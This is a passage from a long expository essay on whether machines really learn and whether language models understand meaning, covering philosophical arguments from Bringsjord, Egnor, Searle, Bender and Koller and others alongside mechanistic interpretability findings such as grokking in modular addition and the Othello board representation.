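An appendix sets this out formally, and its crucial step is that no definition of machine learning mentions proofs. That is true, but it shows only that fitting the definition isn't enough for a machine to meet the three conditions. Mitchell's definition covers both the model y = wx and a large language model without mentioning poetry, yet the language model can write a sonnet. People have to test a trained model to find out whether it can supply proofs. The appendix's conclusion is compatible with this, but the chapter also claims that no machine on the planet, or in the foreseeable future, has what real learning takes.

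### The trouble with toads

Bringsjord and colleagues consider the objection that even toads can learn, though no toad can learn the factorial function in their sense. They agree that no toad can, but reply that the engineers' definition is the absurd one, because a toad that somehow gave the right numbers would count as having learned the function. In their example, a boy called Johnny has learned the function properly. If his teacher shows him a picture of a turtle and asks for its factorial, he won't say 24. He will tell his parents that something is wrong with the teacher. By contrast, an image-recognition system has classified a turtle as a gun with 99% confidence.

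This does not answer the objection that toads do learn something. The chapter reviews six forms of learning from psychology and neuroscience, including conditioning, imitation and picking up regularities in streams of sound. Only learning from instruction might qualify, and only if the pupils could meet the three conditions. By that standard, a child who learns to hit an inflatable doll by watching an adult hit it, as in a well-known experiment by the psychologist Albert Bandura, has not really learned. A nine-year-old who can multiply any two numbers but has never seen a proof has not really learned either.

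The chapter does limit its definition to mathematics and the other formal sciences. It also appeals to ordinary usage, arguing that for over two thousand years people have said that someone has learned an arithmetic function only if she met conditions like these. It is hard to believe that parents and primary-school teachers have used the word so strictly, though mathematicians since Euclid may have.

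Kodelja, a philosopher of education, distinguishes two senses of "real" learning. It can mean learning that actually happens, as opposed to something that only looks like learning. It can also mean the highest form of human learning, in which the learner understands what she has learned and ends up with a justified true belief. On his reading, the argument shows only that machines lack the highest form. He thinks this doesn't mean that they don't learn, since toads also lack it and still learn.

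### Can machines supply the proofs now?

People can at least test for the three conditions. The network in the 2018 example only took in and put out numbers, so nobody could have asked it the parent's questions. A current language model accepts those questions in English and can answer them with proofs.

Models have also proved much harder results. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a formal language in which a program can check each step of a proof. In 2025, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems with proofs in ordinary prose.

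These two kinds of proof need different checks. A prose proof needs a competent reader, because a model can write a flawed proof as fluently as a sound one. The Olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's proofs. Lean can check a formal proof without such a reader, but it verifies only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem.

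The second condition, producing n! for every n, seems harder for a language model to meet, because it can easily make mistakes when it multiplies long numbers token by token. But it can write a short program that computes the factorial and prove that the program is correct. A person asked for 50! would also want paper or a computer, and the condition allows unlimited space.

As an example of what a real learner should be able to prove, the chapter gives "Show that the factorial of every number is even". This is false, since 0! and 1! are both 1. The question is accidentally a good test, because a pupil or a model that had learned the factorial function should object to it.

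A language model may well do the factorial homework partly by drawing on the many similar proofs in its training text. But the pupil has also seen worked examples, and none of the conditions excludes her for that. Someone could also object that the model doesn't understand its proofs, and Bringsjord has defended the philosopher John Searle's argument that computers understand nothing. But the chapter deliberately sets that argument aside and uses tests instead, so its defenders can't require understanding once a machine passes them. By the chapter's own standard, then, some machines now seem to have learned the factorial function.

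Bringsjord and colleagues also say that learning creative writing requires reading good writers, writing stories, learning from people's reactions and trying again. They found it hard to imagine even future machine learning doing this. From the outside, pretraining followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback looks a lot like the procedure they describe, although they also require the learner to understand what it reads.

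### Definitions that include animals

Psychologists need a definition of learning that applies to rats as well as people. Bringsjord and colleagues quote a textbook that defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour that results from experience with particular stimuli or responses. If a model's outputs count as behaviour, training fits this definition quite well, because the changed parameters last and affect what the model does. In-context learning fits less well, because its effects disappear when the conversation ends.

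A definition of this kind is functional, meaning that it depends on what a thing does and not on what the thing is made of. We already treat many verbs this way. Bringsjord and colleagues agree that an autonomous drone really flies, just as an eagle does. They deny that machines learn because they think machines don't do what learning requires, so they don't object in principle to using the verb for a machine.

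Kodelja distinguishes learning that something is true from learning how to do something. A person can know in theory how to play the piano without being able to play it. Philosophers disagree about whether know-how depends on knowing facts. If it doesn't, a program could learn how to play checkers without holding any beliefs about checkers.

He also argues from the simplest case, rote learning. One version of Samuel's program stored the board positions it encountered, together with their scores, which improved its openings. If this is as real as a person's rote learning, then the more advanced methods must be real learning too. But he also cites the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn, who held that even a person learning by rote must understand what is going on. If Hamlyn is right, storing positions isn't the same as rote learning in a person, and the argument fails. Hamlyn's requirement is debatable,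 though, since it would be odd to say that a toddler who can recite the alphabet hasn't learned it.

Kodelja concludes that the answer depends on the definition of learning. In 2019 he placed machine learning on the level of animal learning and the lower forms of human learning, which fits poorly with models that write proofs. But his main conclusion is hard to deny, because two people could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it "learns", and no experiment would settle that. In practice, most people in this dispute also disagree about facts, such as whether a model can justify its answers or handle a case unlike those it trained on. Researchers can investigate these questions without first agreeing on what counts as learning.

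### The book that falls open

The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor argues in Mind Matters' *Can machines really learn?* (2018) that machines do not learn. He imagines a teacher who leaves a mathematics reference book on a table for his students. The binding cracks where they open it most, so the book starts to fall open at the chapters they need. The teacher can speed this up by cracking the binding himself or asking the bookbinder to use less glue. Egnor says computers work on the same principle, because repeated use reinforces some outcomes and suppresses others. In his view, only the students learn, and the book is a tool that has become more useful to them. His follow-up, Mind Matters' *Machines really can learn!* (2018), describes a baseball glove that gradually took the shape of his hand.

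The book is a problem for Mitchell's definition. Suppose it has ten chapters of equal length, and out of every 100 students, 60 need the chapter on multiplication and 40 need the one on calculus. When the book is new, it opens at random, so about 10 of them get the chapter they need. Once it is so worn that it always opens at multiplication, 60 do. Its performance at a task has improved with experience, so it meets every part of the definition except being a computer program. If the book hasn't learned anything, then improving with experience isn't enough for learning.

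But a trained network does several things that the worn book doesn't, such as varying its output with its input. The book opens at multiplication for everybody, including the 40 students who need calculus. Even a small network that received each student's question could send nearly all of them to the right chapter.

A network can also handle inputs it has never received before. Once w has reached 3, the toy model returns 21 for an input of 7, although it trained on a single pair of numbers. It can do this partly because the engineers supplied the rule that the output is a multiple of the input. By contrast, when students open the book at multiplication, they don't make it more likely to open at a chapter nobody has used.

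The binding also cracks wherever students open the book, so if they keep turning to the wrong page, the book will fall open there. A crack in a binding doesn't close, but gradient descent corrects such errors. If w is 4, the next step lowers it. Training does depend on the targets, though, and a language model trained on text full of mistakes will tend to repeat them.

Finally, nothing in the book corresponds to the model that saw three reversed words and went on to reverse a fourth.

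We could therefore write a stricter functional definition that the network meets and the book doesn't. Meeting it would show that the comparison with the book leaves out most of what training achieves. It wouldn't show that a machine learns as people do, because an ordinary spam filter would probably meet most of the definition too.

The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied to Egnor in *I Did Warn You* (2018). He said that a book stores information but a computer also processes it, for example by comparing values and choosing what to do next. He added that human learning itself works by reinforcing some things and suppressing others, as neurobiologists have found. Egnor had written that only humans learn, and Shallit responded that thousands of researchers study learning in animals.

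Egnor (2018), in *Do either machines—or brains—really learn?*, argued that neither machines nor brains learn. On this view, people learn using their brains, just as they walk using their legs, and it is a mistake to say that the part does what the whole person does. This may be right about brains, but it doesn't show that machines can't learn, because a whole machine might learn even if its circuits don't.

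To rule that out, Egnor needs a further premise. He says that learning is acquiring knowledge, and that knowledge is thought that corresponds to reality. He holds that thoughts are always about something, such as his cat or the White House, whereas a lump of matter is never inherently about anything but itself. If that is true, machines can't learn, with or without the book as an example, and the book can't rescue his argument if it is false. So his case depends on whether anything inside a machine could be about a cat.

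## Can a system trained on text understand what its words mean?

Egnor's claim that matter is never about anything concerns intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way a thought or a word can be about something. What a word is about is its reference. "Paris" refers to a city in France, but a language model learns the word in pretraining without any contact with the city.

Researchers have disagreed about whether training on text is enough for understanding. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The respondents answered before ChatGPT came out, and they were judging whether a model could ever understand language, not whether any model did. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer reviewed the dispute in *The Debate Over Understanding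 in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) and, according to van Duijn and colleagues, suggested that the question may have no single answer because there may be different kinds of understanding.

### The man with the rule book

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that no program is enough to produce understanding. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with a batch of Chinese writing. He then gets a second batch, with rules in English for matching its characters to those in the first. When people outside pass in questions in Chinese, he can follow the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

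Searle argued that because the man can run the program without understanding Chinese, running the program isn't enough for understanding. He still thought that machines could think, since he regarded the brain as a machine that does. He assumed that certain brain processes produce intentionality, and inferred that anything else that produced it would need causal powers equal to the brain's.

The argument covers language models too, although nobody wrote their rules by hand, because the man could do their arithmetic with pencil and paper.

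Many critics reply that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can reply that something in his head would then understand Chinese without his knowing it. That sounds absurd, but our intuitions may not be reliable here, because the man could never do this work in practice. At one multiplication per second, he would need nearly 12,000 years to go once through the 375 billion parameters of the largest *K2-Horizon* model, which would produce at most one token.

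Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. We explain why a woman takes an umbrella by saying that she thinks it will rain. If thoughts with content explain behaviour, anyone who says that a system behaves like a speaker without having such thoughts must explain how it does so. Searle could answer that the rules explain everything the Chinese room does. But neurons may also explain everything a brain does, and few people conclude from this that brains have no thoughts.

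Some ways of producing the right answers clearly wouldn't amount to understanding. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in a stored table of conversations. Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. Schüle (2024) calculates in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ sequences of just ten words. A language model differs from Block's machine because it has to compute its answers, but this doesn't answer Searle's argument, since the man in his Chinese room computes too. Better answers can't refute Searle either, because he stipulated that the room's answers were perfect.

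### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains characters using other characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Harnad assumes that a purely symbolic system defines its symbols only by other symbols, and that some symbols must connect to something outside language, such as perception, before any of them can have meaning. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols get this connection. Unlike Searle's argument, Harnad's allows that a computer might understand if it had the right connections to the world.

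Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied similar reasoning to language models. They argue that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands write to each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually starts answering in place of one of them. This works for small talk. But then the other islander asks for help in fending off a bear, and the octopus has no idea what to do, because it has never encountered the things the words refer to. Their reasoning comes to this:

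1. The meaning of an expression is a relation between its form and something outside language.
2. Text contains only form.
3. A learner that observes only one side of a relation can't learn the relation.
4. So a system that trains only on text can't learn meaning.

The octopus story is more persuasive than Searle's room because the octopus is eventually found out and the room never is. But the octopus's failure doesn't carry over well to large models. The islanders had presumably written little about bears, while a current chatbot's training text contains a great deal about them, and the chatbot can give sensible advice about meeting one. Bender and Koller can reply, consistently with their premises, that this advice is still only form, but then the octopus's failure to help with the bear no longer supports their argument.

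### Meaning as a place among other concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning depends on a relation to something outside language. People understand "perpetual motion machine" though no such machine can exist, and they can reason about where a king of San Francisco would live though the city has no king.

Even words for ordinary objects don't seem to get their meaning from the objects we have seen. A country could make its postage stamps out of glass, make them too small to see, or issue them only online, and we would still recognise them as stamps. Piantadosi and Hill suggest this is because we know how stamps relate to letters, payment and delivery. When credit cards became a new way to pay, we knew at once that we could use them to buy stamps.

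On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning consists mostly of its relations to other concepts. In physics, for example, force equals mass times acceleration. This equation doesn't quite define any of the three, and few people could say much about what a force ultimately is, but we still learn something meaningful from how it relates them.

Text might be enough to learn such relations, because the people who wrote it were using their concepts as they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They also cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Some proteins fold around a zinc ion, and AlphaFold often left room for one in exactly the right place, although it had never received data on zinc ions. These examples count against the premise that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it, but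 they don't show that text reveals everything about the other side.

The idea that relations alone fix meaning also faces a difficulty, because the same relations can fit more than one meaning. Piantadosi and Hill say that a symbol means "and" only if it combines in the right way with the symbols for true and false. Suppose a system has two marks, a and b, and a rule for combining them: a with a gives a, and any combination that includes b gives b. If a means true and b means false, this is the rule for "and", because the result is true only when both parts are. But if a means false and b means true, it is the rule for "or". Adding a rule for "not", which turns each mark into the other, leaves both readings possible.

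English has vastly more relations than this, and they may rule out every reading but one, or something outside the system may always be needed to determine which reading is correct. We couldn't find out which by measuring a model's internal states more precisely, because the question is about what determines meaning.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even theories on which meaning comes from inference must include some interaction with the world, as when someone points and says "this is a cat". Piantadosi and Hill partly agree. They treat reference as one part of a word's role and think it matters for some concepts but not others. They don't claim that models capture human concepts perfectly. They think a model without senses lacks some of a word's meaning, just as people lacked some of the meaning of "water" before they knew that water is H₂O.

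### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, object instead to the premise that text contains only form. Suppose ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and your friend Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved this.

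Luke has heard of Peano only in one short article, which made the same mistake, so the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. When he uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because he got the name from a community of speakers whose use of it goes back to Peano. Van Duijn and colleagues note that we can similarly talk about the Andromeda galaxy without ever having perceived it. A speaker who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to beeches by relying on people who can.

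This view is called externalism because it holds that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what her words refer to. If it is right, a model might inherit the reference of the words in its training text through their histories, as Luke did. Whether it does depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses those words. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned language from a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If he writes "Get me out of here!", most of us would take him to be speaking our language.

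*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that a speaker who borrows a word's reference must intend to use the word as others do, a requirement that comes from Saul Kripke, a founder of externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that ants have no such intention and that Luke does. They add that the intention can't require much reflection, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether a model could have such an undemanding intention, and they don't consider their case decisive.

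Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a model's words refer, they haven't shown that the model understands those words. Luke, for example, refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. They also set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using the words.

We also can't simply say that externalism and conceptual role theory together give a model everything it needs. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid its people call "water" isn't H₂O. Before either planet had chemistry, people on both would have drawn the same conclusions about "water", so the word had the same role in their thinking. Yet externalists hold that it referred to different liquids. Someone who thinks the word meant the same on both planets will look for meaning inside the model, while an externalist will look at where its words came from, and no test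 of the model could settle which is the right place to look.

### Living off other people's grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that training on meaningful text does not give a model any understanding. In their view, people have already connected words to the world by perceiving it, acting in it and answering to one another for what they say. A model gets around the grounding problem by using the text these people wrote. It learns that people write "Paris is the capital of France" without learning that this is true.

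They set this out using category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes systems as objects connected by arrows. One chain of arrows leads from a person's situation h, meaning what she knows and wants to find out, through texts that she consults to the propositions she could draw from them. Another leads from the same situation through a prompt and a model's output to the propositions that a reader takes from the output. The model's answer is sound if

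$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

so that everything in it is among the propositions that an idealised person could have drawn from reliable texts. Suppose Alice asks what plants need for photosynthesis, and the reliable answer is light, carbon dioxide and water. "Light and carbon dioxide" is sound, though incomplete. "Light, carbon dioxide and soil" is not, because soil isn't on the list. A refusal to answer is always sound, since it contains no propositions.

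This defines one kind of error precisely, but it doesn't prove that models lack grounding. Floridi and colleagues drew an arrow for experience directly from people to the world, but drew no such arrow for the model. They also define the step from output to meaning as something a human reader does. Someone who thought a model had an indirect connection to the world could draw a different diagram and keep the same definition of soundness.

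The case therefore depends on the philosophical argument, which has difficulty with testimony. Floridi and colleagues accept that a person who has never been to Paris can learn about it from reliable documents, so they need to explain why a model can't learn about it from the same documents. Their best answer is that a person who makes a claim takes responsibility for it, and others can ask her for reasons. When a model receives a low reward in training, its parameters change, but the model doesn't treat the reward as a reason or decide whether to accept it. So people use models when they give each other reasons, but the models don't take part in the exchange. If meaning requires this kind of responsibility, models probably don't mean anything by their words yet. But Piantadosi and Hill's theory doesn't require it, and neither does Fodor's theory of what it takes to have a concept.

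### Grounding by degrees

In most of these arguments, understanding is something a system either has or lacks. Lyre thinks it comes in degrees and has three dimensions, because there are three main kinds of theory of meaning and each captures part of the truth.

Functional grounding depends on relations inside the system. A bishop in chess is whatever moves along diagonals, and a program can learn this without having seen a bishop. Lyre attributes functional grounding to MuZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, but not to Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of moves. Social grounding comes from taking part in a community's use of language. Causal grounding comes from contact with the things words refer to.

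He judges that language models have reasonable functional grounding, weak social grounding, and only indirect causal grounding, through the people who wrote the text. His main evidence is that models form internal representations whose structure resembles that of the world. Experiments can test this part of his case most directly, because researchers can look inside the models.

Keller and Eisenmann also reject the all-or-nothing view, partly because people differ in their cognitive abilities. They argue that failing some tasks doesn't show that a model lacks an ability altogether, and that a simple training objective doesn't show that its internal processing is simple. Both points counter bad reasons for denying that models understand, but neither is a positive reason to think they do.

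Researchers can also disagree about how models score on these dimensions. Lyre thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback gives models a first kind of social grounding, whereas Schüle thinks it mostly controls their output and leaves their core grasp of meaning unchanged. Floridi and colleagues would object to counting indirect causal grounding at all, because they think the grounding belongs to the people who wrote the text.

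### Pictures, sounds and actions

Many of the most capable models now train on images and sound as well as text, so arguments about text-only systems don't apply to them. How much this matters depends on what the images and sound add.

Lyre imagines a man called Papageno, who grows up in a bare room with books, newspapers, radio and a telephone, but no pictures. He is in much the same position as a model trained on text. We could then give him pictures and films, though someone might have faked them all. Next we could let him perceive the world directly but not move, and finally give him full use of his body. His causal grounding improves at each stage, and Lyre sees no single point at which Papageno's words suddenly acquire meaning.

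Floridi and colleagues reply that a photograph is one more representation made by people, so a model that connects the word "Paris" with patterns of pixels has only connected two representations. They say the same about robots, which in their view process sensor data without experiencing the world. In 1980, Searle gave a similar answer to the suggestion of putting the computer inside a robot. He argued that the signals from its camera would reach the man in the room as more symbols, and the man wouldn't know what they meant.

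This reply is weaker against robots than against photographs. Nobody has to compose what a robot's camera records, and an eye also turns light into signals for the brain to process. If a state inside the robot reliably responded to lemons in the right way, that state might satisfy Fodor's theory, which Floridi and colleagues cite to describe how people's words connect to the world. To exclude the robot, they must say it lacks experience or responsibility, so a better camera wouldn't change their conclusion.

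Software agents can act without a body. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it, which gives it feedback on its use of the words "delete" and "file". Such an agent is less like the octopus, which could only listen in on a cable and reply. But the feedback mostly arrives as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on it.

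### Understanding without consciousness

A being is conscious, as the word is used here, if there is something it is like to be that being. A newborn can presumably feel pain but doesn't understand any words, so a being can be conscious without understanding language.

It is harder to say whether understanding requires consciousness. Lyre points to experiments on priming, in which a word that people aren't aware of seeing can affect how they process a related word. This suggests that people can process meaning unconsciously. It doesn't show that something without consciousness could understand language, because the people in the experiments were awake and had learned their language consciously. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* also holds that understanding language doesn't require consciousness. But Floridi and colleagues think that meaning involves commitments and reasons,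 and that these, at least, require a conscious agent.

Someone can hold that a model understands English but feels nothing, or that a future machine might be conscious without understanding the words it produces. If models aren't conscious, it follows that they don't understand only if understanding requires consciousness, and conceptual role theory gives no reason to think it does.

Asking the model doesn't help answer this question. When Lyre asked ChatGPT in November 2023 whether it understood the meaning of its texts, it replied that it had no "understanding or consciousness in the way humans do", an answer that treats understanding and consciousness as the same thing. Lyre suspects that OpenAI had trained it to avoid any suggestion that it was conscious or a person.

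## What have researchers found inside trained models?

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes between the prompt and the answer, so they don't have to rely on the model's own account of whether it understands. In a field called mechanistic interpretability, they try to work out what those numbers represent and how the model uses them.

### Reading a concept, then changing it

At every layer, a language model represents each token as a vector, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers search these vectors for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable property. A feature is often a direction in the space, and texts with the property lie further along it than texts without it.

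Researchers can find a feature by training a probe, a small separate model that takes the vectors as input. Suppose we want to know whether a layer's vectors encode whether a text is about bridges. We run many texts through the model, some about bridges and some not, and record a vector x for each. A linear probe learns a direction w and a number b that make the score w·x + b positive for the bridge texts and negative for the rest. If the vectors had only two dimensions, w might be (2, −1) and b −2. A text with the vector (3, 1) would then score 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, and one with the vector (1, 2) would score 2 − 2 − 2 = −2.

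If the probe also sorts new texts correctly, the layer contains information about bridges or about something that tends to occur with them. For example, if all the texts that weren't about bridges were about food, the probe may have found a direction for large structures instead.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. You can judge how hard a computer's processor is working from the noise of its fan, but the processor doesn't use the noise. Researchers therefore also change the activity along a direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. This is a stronger test because it can show that the feature affects the output.

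Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a case where the two tests gave different results. They gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish with various tasks, and could read "Spanish" off its activity in all of them. When they replaced the "Spanish" component with "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect an inserted French sentence. Results were similar for eight passages. The probe-like reading alone would have suggested that the model used this representation in every task.

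### A network that learned to add

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely what a very small network had learned. Its task was addition modulo 113, in which numbers start again from 0 after 112, as the hours on a clock do after 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of its training pairs right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) write in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that somebody discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

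The network had learned to add by turning numbers into angles. It represents a number a by the cosine and sine of an angle wa, and combines two numbers using the rules for adding angles:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

We can check this on an ordinary clock, where each hour is 30°. Nine o'clock is 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1. Five o'clock is 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. The first rule gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°, or two o'clock, which is five hours after nine. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same point on the circle as 60°, so there is no need to subtract 12 hours.

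The network then scores every possible answer c by cos w(a + b − c), which is 1 for the right answer. But on a single circle with 113 positions, the answers next to the right one would score 0.998. The network solves this by using five circles at once, on which each step goes 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as far. Different wrong answers score close to 1 on different circles. On the first, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one position short of a full turn. But when the scores from all five circles are added with equal weight, that answer gets 1.4 and the right one gets 5.

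To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed each of the five frequencies from the network's output in turn, which made the loss much worse. Removing everything except those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the ten directions that carry the five sines and cosines raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

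They also traced how the rule developed. For the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between then and pass 9,400, the circuit for adding angles gradually formed, although performance on new pairs barely changed. Over the next few thousand passes the network lost its memorised answers, and accuracy jumped only then. Weight decay, a setting that keeps pushing weights towards zero, caused this change. Adding angles takes smaller weights than memorising the examples, so weight decay favoured the general method. Without it or some similar pressure, the network never grokked.

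This shows that gradient descent can do more than store examples or count how often things occur together. Nobody gave the network any trigonometry, and it correctly answers thousands of sums that it never trained on. But it can't use its rule for anything else, such as adding modulo 100, proving that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, or counting apples. By Evans's generality constraint, it doesn't have the concept of addition.

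It is also unclear how far the result generalises. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric rules in a network that adds numbers shown as images. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for the same task.

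Findings can also depend on the mathematics researchers use. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks that multiply modulo a prime do so by adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. The networks had seemed to use a messier method, involving every frequency, because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to adding the numbers themselves. When researchers find no simple rule, they may therefore have used the wrong mathematics to look for it.

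### The Othello model

In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues studied a model that predicted moves in the board game Othello. Each move traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what is on the board. They trained the model, which was based on GPT-2, only on lists of moves and never gave it the rules. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data, and the model still produced legal moves in those games.

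Linear probes did poorly at reading the board from the model's activity, but more complex probes got as few as 1.7% of squares wrong. A sceptic could reply that a complex enough program might also find jet streams in a climate model that has no variable for them, and nobody would say that the climate model understands them.

This objection became much weaker later that year. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the model represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes identified the owner of each disc almost perfectly. Both teams also changed the model's representation of the board, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

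In 2025, Yuan and Søgaard found similar board representations in larger and newer language models. But the Othello model doesn't rely only on its board representation. In 2024, Lin and colleagues found many narrow rules in the model, such as one that updates certain squares when a player moves to A4 and particular neighbouring squares are occupied. They also found neurons that track how far the game has gone and make edge moves more likely near the end. Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the model relied less on its board representation in the last few moves, perhaps because shortcuts were good enough by then.

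### Three levels of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz use results like these to distinguish three levels of understanding. They think understanding is mainly grasping how things are connected, and each level involves a different kind of connection.

At the level of conceptual understanding, a model connects the different ways one thing can appear. The main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature responded to the bridge's name in several languages, to descriptions and to photographs, and its strongest responses came only when the bridge was present. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

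This combines a reading with an intervention, and it resembles the reliable activation that Fodor's theory of concepts requires. Whether activation by words and pictures counts as a connection to the bridge itself depends on the arguments about meaning. But Wu (2026) cautions in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that turning a feature up far beyond its normal range doesn't fully show what it normally does.

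The method used to find such features can also be disputed. Models represent more features than they have neurons, so the features overlap. Researchers separate them with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which is trained to reproduce the model's activity using only a few of its own neurons at a time. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that some of the features the autoencoder finds may be statistical artefacts.

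State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball. Interventions suggest that models recall many such facts in the layers between attention steps, where activity representing a person or place triggers activity representing stored facts about them. The Othello model also updates its representation of the board as the game proceeds, but it is a limited example because the board has only 64 squares and both players can see all of it.

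A model has principled understanding when it replaces many separate facts with one rule that produces them all, as the network for modular addition did. Researchers have found other reusable circuits in commercial models, including one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that detects when a line of text is nearly full. Beckmann and Queloz call this kind of understanding "crystallized" because the circuit stays fixed after training. Working out a new principle during use would be "fluid" understanding, and the addition network provides no evidence of that.

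Their highest level is a lower standard for understanding than many people would set. The addition network meets it without being able to explain anything, so someone who thinks understanding requires giving reasons won't be persuaded that the network understands. The three levels are still useful because they define what researchers should look for.

### Several mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz warn that finding one good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model generally relies on it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the sum is around 92, others work out that the last digit is 5, and together they produce 95. In other cases, one mechanism overrides another. Researchers have found a circuit that checks whether an argument is logically valid, but a model may still reject a valid argument because a premise sounds absurd (for example, that all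 vegetation is an institution).

Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated some of these mechanisms by removing weights that matter only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but it could still largely reason logically and answer questions about text it was given.

Beckmann and Queloz compare a model to a huge committee whose members vary widely in expertise and mostly work alone. When a person answers many questions correctly, we usually infer that she understands the subject. The same inference is riskier for a model, because a large collection of shortcuts might give the same answers. People use shortcuts too, but they can often notice that one has failed and replace it with a principle.

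### Unspoken words

Gurnee and colleagues provide evidence that at least some of these mechanisms share information. For each single-token word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated the direction in the model's internal activity that most directly makes the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later, averaged over 1,000 texts. By measuring activity along these directions, they can list words that the model is ready to output but may never produce.

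For example, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped it for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They made similar swaps on 50 prompts that each needed an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed as predicted in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

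The "spider" direction might already have contained some of the answer "8", which would make the result less interesting. To check, the researchers compared these swaps with swaps of the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate word worked only if they did it earlier than swapping the answer, typically by about 17% of the model's depth, so the model seems to have computed the animal first and then how many legs it has.

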